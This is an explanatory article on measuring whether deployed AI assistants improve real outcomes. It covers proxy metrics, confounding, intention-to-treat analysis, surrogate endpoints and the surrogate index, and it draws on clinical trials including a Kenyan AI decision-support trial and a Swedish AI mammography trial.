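# Measuring whether deployed AI assistants improve real outcomes

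## Proxies, outcomes and causal effects

AI assistants, most of which now run on large language models, answer questions, draft documents, write code and give advice. Hospitals, schools and companies buy them, and people use them at home, hoping to improve outcomes such as a patient's recovery, a pupil's grasp of fractions or the number of customer problems a support agent solves. These outcomes are slow and expensive to observe, so developers and buyers mostly track proxy metrics, which stand in for the outcomes and are quicker or cheaper to collect. Examples include exam scores, thumbs-up ratings and weekly user counts. A change in a proxy does not show that the outcome has changed, and the methods for testing whether it has come mostly from medicine and economics.

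### From a model's output to an outcome

For an AI assistant to improve an outcome in someone's life, the model must produce a good answer, a person must use it, that person must do something differently, and the change must lead to a better result. The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), written by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, and about thirty outside experts, divides evaluation along nearly the same lines, into model, product, user and impact.

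Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, belong to the first step. Usage counts belong to the second. Ratings are harder to place. People judge the output when they rate a single reply and the experience when they answer a satisfaction survey, but they usually do both before anyone knows how things turned out. Even heavy use may not improve outcomes. In the playbook's examples, a student can use a tutoring app heavily and learn nothing, and an unhealthy eater can talk to a chatbot every day and keep the same diet.

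Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared how well models did alone with how well people did using them. Given ten medical scenarios directly, three models from 2024 named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 British adults, most of whom had one of the same models to consult. In those conversations the models named a relevant condition only about 66% to 73% of the time, partly, it seems, because people left out symptoms. These participants' own final answers included one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Scores on exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. The gap between models alone and people using them may well be smaller for newer models, but exam scores couldn't show that either.

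*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities that measured the quality of an AI assistant's advice, clinicians' use of it and patient outcomes. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and rated about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about a fifth of those cases and partly in more than half. Clinicians with the assistant wrote better notes than colleagues without it. An evaluation of only the advice or the notes would have reported a success, but the two groups' patients gave the same median satisfaction score, and the rate of treatment failure did not differ significantly.

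It is less clear how often the steps diverge in this way. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 deployment cases in which good test results and real usefulness diverged. It describes a recurring mistake called "proxy displacement", which is treating a convenient metric as a valid measure without evidence that it is one. The cases illustrate failure and are not a random sample of deployments, and some concern older prediction tools rather than assistants. They therefore show that the gap can occur in many fields, but not how often it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the more guarded claim that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. A proxy metric can still be useful as a surrogate endpoint, a measure used to infer the effect on the outcome, but only if there is evidence that the effect on the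 proxy predicts the effect on the outcome.

### What counts as an effect

An assistant helped a patient only if the same patient would have done worse without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the standard notation for this comparison, building on work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Each person u has two potential outcomes, which are Y₁(u) with the treatment and Y₀(u) with the alternative. The causal effect on that person is Y₁(u) − Y₀(u). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, and Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the usual one. Nobody can see that child's score after both versions of the year, and the same is true for a child who uses an AI tutor.

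A causal effect is defined relative to an alternative. The question "Does the tutor work?" can't be answered until someone specifies the comparator, which might be no help at all, a textbook, a human teacher or last year's chatbot. The same tutor could easily do better than the textbook and worse than the teacher. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 people who run trials of AI assistance described control groups that ranged from participants with basic internet search to participants with access to human experts.

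Mondal and Bhardwaj define the utility of an AI system as a person's capability after using it minus their capability before. They let "before" mean either the person's starting level or what the person could do unassisted at the same later date. Only the second meaning matches Holland's definition in general. Children get better at arithmetic over a year under almost any teaching, and most minor infections clear up by themselves, so the change from a person's starting level includes a good deal of improvement that would have happened without the assistant.

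Holland addresses the problem by estimating the average effect over a population, E[Y₁] − E[Y₀], where E means the average, instead of the effect on an individual. The two averages can come from different groups of people, but the estimate can be biased if the groups differ in ways that affect the outcome.

### A gap with no effect behind it

Take a company with 100 strong staff and 100 weak staff, and an assistant that does nothing whatever. Strong staff succeed at 90% of their tasks and weak staff at 60%, with or without it. Strong staff like new tools, and 80% of them adopt it; only 20% of weak staff do. If each person has one task, the expected results are these:

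| | Adopters | Successes among adopters | Non-adopters | Successes among non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong staff | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Weak staff | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| All staff | 100 | 84 | 100 | 66 |

Adopters succeed 84% of the time and non-adopters 66%. A dashboard would show an 18-point advantage for the assistant, all of it due to who chose to adopt. This is confounding, which occurs when users and non-users differ in something (here, ability) that also affects the outcome. In the notation above, the dashboard shows E[Y₁ | adopts] − E[Y₀ | does not adopt] = 0.84 − 0.66, while the effect is E[Y₁] − E[Y₀] = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Confounding can also make a tool look harmful. If 80% of the weak staff and 20% of the strong staff adopted this same ineffective tool, it would appear to lower the success rate by 18 points.

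A raw comparison of Korean workers who use generative AI with those who don't would surely reflect differences in schooling to some extent. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that Korean workers with a four-year degree adopt generative AI at significantly higher rates than those with a high school education or less. Better-educated people also tend to do better without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) finds that, among participants without AI, those with more education outperformed those with less by 0.548 standard deviations on a business task. The two studies cover different populations, so multiplying their results would not give the size of the bias.

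A manager who knew which staff were strong could compare strong adopters with strong non-adopters, find 90% in both groups, and see that the apparent effect of adoption wasn't real. That works for the traits a company has on record, which usually don't include motivation.

Randomisation deals with the traits nobody recorded. If a coin toss assigns each member of staff to a group, about 50 strong and 50 weak people land in each, because the toss doesn't depend on ability. Each group then succeeds about 75% of the time (45 plus 30 out of 100), and the gap disappears. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* explains that randomised groups are similar on average in every baseline characteristic, including those that nobody measured or could measure. A single run of coin tosses can still put 57 strong people in one group, and such chance imbalances are a bigger concern when a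 trial randomises a few dozen clinicians or schools than when it randomises thousands of individuals.

### Who was assigned and who used it

Randomising access to a tool doesn't ensure that people use it. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of more than 7,000 knowledge workers with access to an assistant, in which the average participant used it in 41% of the weeks. Dropping the people who never opened it from the analysis is a serious mistake.

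Suppose the company offers its useless assistant to a random half of the staff. Of the 50 strong people offered it, 40 take it up, and of the 50 weak people, 10 do. The users succeed 84% of the time and the control group 75%. Comparing these figures suggests a 9-point benefit, even though the trial was properly randomised and the assistant has no effect. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this error by keeping everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the tool, so it compares 75% with 75%.

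Merrick Zwarenstein's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, in the James Lind Library, describes a trial of the drug anturane after heart attacks. The submitted results left out a number of patients, and when a statistician put them back, the finding was no longer statistically significant.

Intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering the assistant, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it. If a tool added 10 points for users and half the staff used it, the estimated effect would be 5 points. An employer deciding whether to buy licences probably wants the 5-point estimate, while an employee who is certain to use the tool wants one closer to 10.

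These are different estimands. An estimand is the exact effect a study sets out to estimate, defined by who is studied, what they receive, what it is compared with, which outcome is measured and when. The US drug regulator's guidance, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2021), distinguishes the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number). It also recommends that researchers decide beforehand how to handle events after treatment starts, such as a patient stopping the drug or adding another. For AI, the equivalents would be a worker abandoning the assistant in week two or switching to another.

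### Reading the numbers

Trials often report results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the adopters' 84% success rate gives odds of 84 to 16, or 5.25, and the non-adopters' 66% gives odds of 66 to 34, or about 1.94. The odds ratio is 5.25 divided by 1.94, or about 2.7. Adopters were only about 1.27 times as likely to succeed (84% divided by 66%), but readers can easily misread the odds ratio as "nearly three times as likely to succeed". For rare events, the two ratios are nearly equal.

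In the Kenyan trial, the adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favours the assistant because it means lower odds of failure. The interval is a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data; intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies if the method's assumptions held. Here the range extends from a large reduction in the odds to a slight increase, and it includes 1, which would mean no difference. Agweyu and colleagues reported the absolute range as 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), but the 0.77 comes from a model that allows for differences between facilities and clinicians.

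*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes that any well-scoped finding should fit into one sentence containing all of these parts. Readers can then see where the finding stops applying. For Kenya, the sentence would be roughly: among patients at 16 primary care facilities between April and July 2025, assigning clinicians to the assistant, compared with the same record system without it, changed the odds of treatment failure within 14 days by an estimated factor of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08).

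### Ideal conditions and ordinary ones

A tool that works when experts supervise its use can fail when busy people use it. Efficacy is the effect under ideal conditions, and effectiveness is the effect in ordinary use. In trial design, the distinction goes back to Schwartz and Lellouch's *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (1967), which called trials "explanatory" if they test how a treatment works and "pragmatic" if they help someone choose between treatments. *Making trials matter* pairs the explanatory attitude with efficacy and the pragmatic one with effectiveness.

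Their example compared radiotherapy for cancer, given alone, with radiotherapy given after 30 days of a sensitising drug. A researcher who wants to know whether the drug makes radiation work better should make the radiotherapy-only patients wait 30 days too, so that the groups differ only in the drug. If the aim is to learn which treatment to offer, those patients should start at once, as they would in a real hospital. Trials of an AI tutor involve the same choice. Giving the control group equal time with a non-AI program would isolate what the AI contributes, but a school deciding what to buy needs to know how the tutor compares with whatever pupils do now.

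Most trials fall between the two. Agweyu and colleagues describe theirs as a test of effectiveness, since clinicians were free to ignore the assistant and often did. Bean and colleagues let people chat however they liked, which is close to ordinary use, but the chats were about written scenarios rather than people's own symptoms.

### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a study's measures and conditions match what the researchers mean to study. Passing tests is an imperfect measure of software quality. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research in which nearly 40% of the solutions from high-scoring coding systems contained security vulnerabilities. Even a flawless trial would give what *Principles and Guidelines* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question" if it used "tests passed" as its outcome when the researchers meant to study software quality.

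Internal validity concerns whether the assistant caused the difference between the groups in the study. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that this is unusually hard to establish in AI trials because anyone in the control group can open a chatbot, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial can rarely get the drug. If enough control participants use a chatbot, the measured benefit shrinks towards zero even when the assistant helps. Spillover between participants and mid-trial changes of model version can also distort the comparison.

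External validity is the extent to which a sound result carries over to other people, tasks and settings. One interviewee wanted to study AI in legal work and recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Even if the effect on the students is real, it may not predict how much a partner with twenty years' experience would gain. Longer trials in real workplaces would help, but they also give the control group more time and more reasons to start using AI.

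## When a proxy metric can stand in for an outcome

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed likely that these drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 patients and found a drug that suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They randomly assigned only those patients to drug or placebo, so the drugs had already improved the proxy metric in everyone the trial compared.

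Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the three drugs, died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). That is roughly one extra death for every 22 patients treated, and the relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. The final count showed a similar gap; NEJM Journal Watch reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A follow-up trial of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early, partly because of excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a history of both trials.

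Medicine still relies heavily on surrogate endpoints. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. While writing this reporting guideline, they looked for a published trial report that properly showed how participants had learned that the primary outcome was a surrogate, but couldn't find one.

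### Prentice's criteria

Prentice's *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989) gives the classic definition of a surrogate, which is a measure that can replace the true endpoint in a test of whether treatments differ at all. If the treatments have the same effect on the surrogate, they must have the same effect on the true endpoint, and vice versa.

Prentice turned this into two conditions. Let λ be the rate at which the true endpoint (death, say) occurs at time t, S the history of the surrogate up to then, and x the treatment:

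λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

The second condition is the easy one. It requires the surrogate to carry some information about who will die. The first requires that, among people with the same surrogate history, the death rate doesn't depend on which treatment they had. In other words, the surrogate has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. (Prentice also rules out the odd case in which changes in the surrogate cancel out exactly and leave average risk where it was.)

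Extra heartbeats met the second condition but failed the first. If the drugs had affected survival only through extra heartbeats, patients on the drugs should have died less often than patients on placebo, or at worst equally often. They died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the heart recordings didn't capture.

Whether a measure works as a surrogate for an outcome depends on the intervention. Prentice points out that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but would be unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs, which act by a different path. Similarly, homework scores may track understanding quite well when a teacher's explanations raise them, but badly when an AI assistant supplies the answers.

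Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using proxies in place of outcomes, and cited a large heart-disease prevention trial as a reason. The trial produced important differences between its two groups in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, all well-established risk factors, but not the expected difference in coronary deaths. One possible explanation is that lowering a risk factor can take years to reduce deaths. Another is that it never fully undoes the harm the risk factor has already caused.

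### Why correlation is not enough

A correlation between proxy and outcome supports only Prentice's second condition. Suppose patients recover more often when clinicians follow guidelines. Experienced clinicians may both follow guidelines more and notice more of what the guidelines leave out. An assistant that gets everyone to follow the guidelines won't help them notice what is left out, so recovery will improve by less than the correlation suggests. This is the same confounding as in the previous section, but here it distorts the link between proxy and outcome and can remain even in a perfectly randomised trial.

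A proxy metric, or surrogate, can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) coined the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal criteria in the literature.

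A proxy can improve while the outcome worsens even without a harmful side effect like that of the heart drugs. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a subscription service that increases engagement among users who were unlikely to leave and slightly reduces it among users who were close to leaving. With invented numbers, suppose the service has 800 loyal subscribers and 200 wavering ones. A redesign adds two visits a week for each loyal subscriber and removes half a visit for each wavering one, and 20 of the wavering group cancel as a result. Average visits rise by 1.5 a week, since (800 × 2 − 200 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 1.5, while retention falls by two percentage points. The extra visits came from people who were staying anyway, and visiting more often didn't make anyone leave. A tutoring app could easily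 produce the same pattern if its strongest pupils did most of the additional practice.

### Checking a proxy across many trials

The most persuasive evidence for a surrogate comes from past trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Each trial is one point on a graph that plots the treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate. If the points lie close to a line, a treatment's effect on the surrogate in a new trial reasonably predicts its effect on the outcome.

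This trial-level association differs from individual-level association, in which people with a better surrogate tend to have a better outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* contrasts two trial protocols. One justified its surrogate, the speed of the pulse wave through the arteries, with evidence that people with worse readings have more heart disease. The other cited a meta-analysis of randomised trials linking reductions in blood pressure to fewer cardiovascular events and deaths, which is much stronger support. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a similar ranking used by agencies that decide which treatments to pay for. They rank biological plausibility lowest, individual-level association next and trial-level association highest. Germany's agency also has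 numerical thresholds. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* applies them, treating a correlation of 0.85 or more between treatment effects as strong support and one of 0.7 or less as weak.

Many surrogates in official use lack strong evidence linking them to the clinical outcome. Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined 37 markers that the US drug regulator lists as possible primary endpoints for chronic diseases other than cancer. *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says* (FDAnews, 2024) reports that 22 of them had no meta-analysis showing a strong association with the clinical outcome. Some of these markers may still be good surrogates, but trial results haven't shown that they are.

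The graph can also show a relationship that doesn't exist. In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied the use of late-stage cancers as a surrogate for cancer deaths. They simulated sets of ten trials, each with 20,000 people per group, of a screening test that affected neither measure. The usual regression still found a significant relationship between the two in 94% of the sets. This happened because a group that has fewer late-stage cancers by chance will also, on average, have fewer cancer deaths, since late-stage cancers cause most of the deaths. Across ten trials, these chance differences produce a correlation that looks like evidence for the surrogate. In a more realistic mixture of trials, where some had real effects but the effects on the two measures were unrelated, the false positive rate was 17%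 with 20,000 people per group and 7% with 100,000.

Technology companies have had the same problem with their own experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities on predicting long-run effects from short experiments. One remedy it describes is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then compare the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the outcome in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance errors are independent, so they no longer make the proxy and the outcome look more closely related than they are.

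Checks like these need many comparable trials, which are easier to accumulate for blood-pressure drugs than for AI assistants. The Kenyan trial provides one data point for clinical assistants (better notes, no clear change in treatment failure), but estimating how changes in note quality relate to changes in treatment failure requires more trials.

### The surrogate index

Economists have worked out a method for cases where a trial has finished but its long-term outcome is still years away. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into a single prediction of the outcome and compare the average prediction in the two groups. The method needs two datasets, neither of which is complete:

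| | Treatment (W) | Short-term measures (S) | Background traits (X) | Long-term outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Known | Known | Known | Missing |
| Historical records | Missing | Known | Known | Known |

An analyst first uses the historical records to estimate the average outcome for people with given short-term measures and background traits. This is the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], in the historical records

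The analyst then calculates the index for each person in the trial. If the trial was randomised, the estimated long-term effect is the difference between the group averages:

τ = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0], in the trial

If there is only one short-term measure and it has a straight-line relationship with the outcome, multiplication gives the predicted effect on the outcome. For example, if each extra point on a reading test goes with $100 more in later yearly earnings, and a tutor raises scores by three points, the predicted effect is $300 more a year.

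The prediction equals the true effect only under three strong assumptions. Treatment in the trial must be unconfounded among people with the same background traits, which randomisation ensures. Surrogacy, which is Prentice's first condition, requires that among people in the trial with the same S and X, Y has the same distribution with or without treatment. Comparability requires that people with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in the historical records as in the trial. A link between test scores and earnings measured in the 1990s may not hold for today's pupils, and one measured before AI may not hold for pupils who use it.

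Researchers can't test surrogacy or comparability with the two datasets, because neither records both the treatment and the outcome for the same person. Surrogacy fails if an unrecorded trait, such as motivation, affects both the short-term measures and the outcome, even when the treatment works entirely through those measures. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for that situation.

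Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside County, 4,405 people had been randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using that result, the researchers built an index from data on 13,725 people in three other counties. Using only the first six quarters of data on work, earnings and welfare, they predicted an effect of 6.1 points. If they had assumed that the early effect would last, they would have predicted 11.7 points, nearly double the actual effect, because the programme's benefits faded.

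This result is impressive, but some of the accuracy is built in, because the outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, including the six used for the prediction. Those six account for about two of the 6.4 points. The accuracy also depended on using six quarters. With one quarter, the index predicted an effect of only 1.1 points. With three or fewer, treatment still predicted the outcome among people with the same short-term measures, so the surrogacy assumption failed. Athey and colleagues could see this only because they had the nine-year data. They suggest building a library of indices that have passed such tests for particular kinds of programme.

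Other tests have had worse results. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that varied how many adverts listeners heard. Several methods that relied on observational data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. They also warn that a surrogate index often produces a narrower confidence interval than the real outcome would. That interval accounts for chance error but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

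### A worked example

Suppose an AI assistant for clinicians raises the share of consultations that follow the guideline from 60% to 75%. Past records show that 90% of patients recover when the clinician follows the guideline and 80% when the clinician doesn't. The surrogate index therefore has two values, 0.90 and 0.80. The predicted gain in the recovery rate is 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.5 percentage points.

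Suppose the assistant also distracts clinicians. They look at the screen more and the patient less, which lowers recovery by two points in every assisted consultation, whether or not the clinician follows the guideline.

| | Follows guideline | Does not follow | Overall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60%, of whom 90% recover | 40%, of whom 80% recover | 86.0% |
| Assistant, as predicted from the proxy | 75%, of whom 90% recover | 25%, of whom 80% recover | 87.5% |
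| Assistant, with less attention | 75%, of whom 88% recover | 25%, of whom 78% recover | 85.5% |

The assistant's true effect is to lower the recovery rate by half a percentage point. Surrogacy fails among patients whose clinicians followed the guideline. In the table, 88% of them recover with the assistant and 90% without it.

The prediction may also overstate the gain because clinicians sometimes depart from a guideline when a patient is unusually ill, and such patients recover less often regardless of treatment. If following the guideline accounts for only four of the ten points between the 90% and 80% recovery rates, the predicted gain drops to 0.15 × 0.04, or 0.6 points, before accounting for any loss of attention.

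Athey and colleagues derive limits on how wrong the prediction can be. If the outcome can take any value and the treatment's other effects are unrestricted, the data are consistent with a true effect of any size. If those other effects are at most c in size and the historical records are comparable, the true effect lies within c of the prediction. In the clinic, then, the assistant could do net harm only if it lowered recovery by more than 1.5 points through other routes. People who know the clinic may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

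Measuring recovery directly would settle the matter, but it would require a much larger trial. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs about 150 consultations per group to detect the change in guideline-following, about 8,000 to detect a 1.5-point gain in recovery, and about 77,000 to detect a half-point loss. These figures treat every consultation as independent. A real trial would need more because each clinician sees many patients.

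### Optimising against a proxy

A proxy can also stop working because people rely on it. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns in the money supply tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. People often shorten it to the idea that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

Choosing the version with the highest proxy score is enough to make the proxy overstate the improvement in outcomes, though this is a mild form of the problem. Suppose a developer tests many versions of a clinical assistant and ships the one that scores highest on following guidelines. Each version's score is P = Y + N, where Y is the part that helps patients and N is everything else that raises the score, such as notes that record an examination nobody did. If Y and N are independent and each follows a bell curve,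 the fraction of a version's lead over the average that comes from Y is, on average, Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(N)). When Y and N vary equally, a version that scores ten points above average is about five points above average on Y. If developers then find more ways to inflate the notes, so that N's variance becomes four times Y's, a version with the same ten-point lead is only about two points above average on Y.

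Patients still gain something in this version. They can end up worse off if N also does harm, for instance if clinicians take time away from listening to perfect their notes.

Old data cannot reveal the problem because nobody was trying to raise N when it was collected. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues report gave the example of a company that finds that users who are active seven days after an experiment starts tend to be active at sixty days too. If the company then sent everybody a notification every seven days, day-seven activity would go up, but the new visits would come from the notification and would be weak evidence that people value the product. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about adverts. Clicks may predict purchases when the adverts are informative, but they stop doing so for clickbait. A second measure, such as time on the seller's website,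 makes the target harder to hit by accident. For the same reason, several different tests are a better guide than one when schools teach to the test.

Large platforms provide some direct evidence that a change can increase usage at first and reduce it later. Facebook removed several quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users were more active on most measures after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years. At the search engine Bing, deliberately worse results made people work harder at refining their searches, and they gradually came back less often. A team that counted searches as a sign of success could have mistaken the first effect for an improvement.

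The workshop participants nevertheless thought such reversals were rare, and that the published literature exaggerates them because they make good stories. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which also draws on Netflix experiments, argues that a company can do better overall by running many short tests and accepting some mistakes than by waiting for long-term results each time.

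That is probably right for a streaming service choosing between small changes, but it transfers less well to AI assistants in clinics or schools. Much of the platform evidence compares a metric with the same metric a few weeks or months later, which is a far smaller jump than predicting a user's health from their rating of a chatbot. The long-run outcomes are mostly commercial, such as retention. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the results look very bad, so the experiments that run long are skewed towards good results. The participants also named launching a new product, or radically changing one, among the cases where simple proxies do badly.

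### From cancers found to deaths prevented

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how close a good study can get to measuring an outcome instead of a proxy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In one group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images and helped them find cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read each image without AI.

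Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and false alarms were equally common in both. Detection is the weakest evidence of benefit, though, because finding a cancer early helps a woman only if it changes what happens to her.

The next measure is the rate of interval cancers, which was the trial's primary outcome. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% lower with AI. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The investigators designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it did. It didn't establish a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening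 results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference as one. Larger and more aggressive interval cancers were also less common with AI, but the counts are small (38 against 48 for larger tumours) and the investigators report them only descriptively.

The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, about 75 more, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found after the two years were up. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case finding them raised the detection rate and led to unnecessary treatment. The trial's figures don't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

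Deaths from breast cancer, the final outcome, have not yet been measured. Even a clear fall in interval or late-stage cancers would not guarantee fewer deaths. Long and colleagues note that some aggressive tumours may remain deadly even when doctors catch them early. Prentice examined the same problem for mammography in 1989 and found that a definition of "advanced cancer" must meet two competing requirements. It must be broad enough that women outside it face almost no risk of dying from the disease, and narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not screening found their cancer.

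Mortality trials are expensive because they need many participants and years of follow-up. Long and colleagues cite an early mammography trial that compared screening with ordinary care in 62,000 women over 18 years. Both groups in the Swedish trial had screening, so any difference in deaths is likely to be smaller, and detecting it would require an even larger or longer trial. By the time that trial produced results, hospitals would almost certainly be using a different version of the AI.

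## A pragmatic trial of AI decision support in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They hold a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, and they often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built them a tool called AI Consult. As an officer fills in a patient's record, the tool sends the text to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and shows a green signal for no concerns, yellow for a minor issue or red for a critical one. The officer decides how to respond to the signal.

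Agweyu and colleagues switched the tool on for 52 randomly chosen officers and left it off for 51 others. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and had research assistants phone the patients after 3 and 14 days to find out whether treatment had failed. Failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

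### How pragmatic the trial was

Most trials fall somewhere between explanatory and pragmatic, so it helps to ask which parts of a trial resemble ordinary care. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) splits this question into nine domains. Researchers score each domain from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) while designing the trial, to check that their choices suit its purpose.

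| Domain | What it asks | The Kenyan trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Are these the people who would get the intervention in usual care? | Most patients with an acute complaint; no emergencies or routine check-ups |
| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into enrolling people? | Research assistants sought written consent before each consultation |
| Setting | How different is the place from usual care? | Working clinics, all in one private urban network |
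| Organisation | Does the trial add staff, skills or resources? | Usual staff and record system, plus the AI |
| Flexibility (delivery) | How tightly does the protocol control delivery? | Officers free to accept, change or ignore advice |
| Flexibility (adherence) | How hard do researchers push people to comply? | No incentives or enforcement |
| Follow-up | How closely do researchers track participants? | Two rounds of phone calls, with repeat attempts |
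| Primary outcome | Does it matter to participants? | Treatment failure, as judged by a panel of physicians |
| Primary analysis | Does it include all the data? | Patients grouped by their officer's assignment, with some exclusions |

The trial was most pragmatic in how officers used the AI, and somewhat less so in recruitment and follow-up. For Penda's managers, the setting is about as close as possible to usual care, but for a rural public clinic it is very different. *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* (Norton, Loudon and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scoring tool for trials that try to change what clinicians do, and its version gives low scores to trials run in a single delivery system.

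The main analysis also left out more patients than the term "intention-to-treat" suggests. It included 9,347 (88%) of the 10,591 patients who consented. Most of the rest had seen an officer who hadn't agreed to take part, or had seen more than one officer. The investigators lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Those numbers are small for a trial of this size, but they could still matter because the result is based on only 196 treatment failures.

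### Randomising clinicians instead of patients

Randomizing individual patients would have been statistically more efficient, but officers learn from the tool. An officer who gets a warning about missing vital signs on Monday will probably record them on Tuesday, even for a patient assigned to care without AI. Control patients would then benefit from the tool, and the measured effect would shrink.

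There is good evidence that this happens. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the same tool at 15 of these clinics in the months before the trial. Among officers who had the tool, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. The share stayed between 45% and 50% among officers for whom the tool ran in the background without showing its responses.

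Agweyu and colleagues therefore ran a cluster-randomised trial, assigning each officer and all of that officer's patients to the same group. Randomising whole clinics would also have prevented control officers from learning from colleagues who used the AI, but with only 16 clinics the two groups could easily have differed a lot by chance. In the trial, AI users and non-users worked in the same buildings. One clinician in the earlier study reported better notes with "a ripple effect on non users of AI". A configuration error also briefly gave some control officers the tool.

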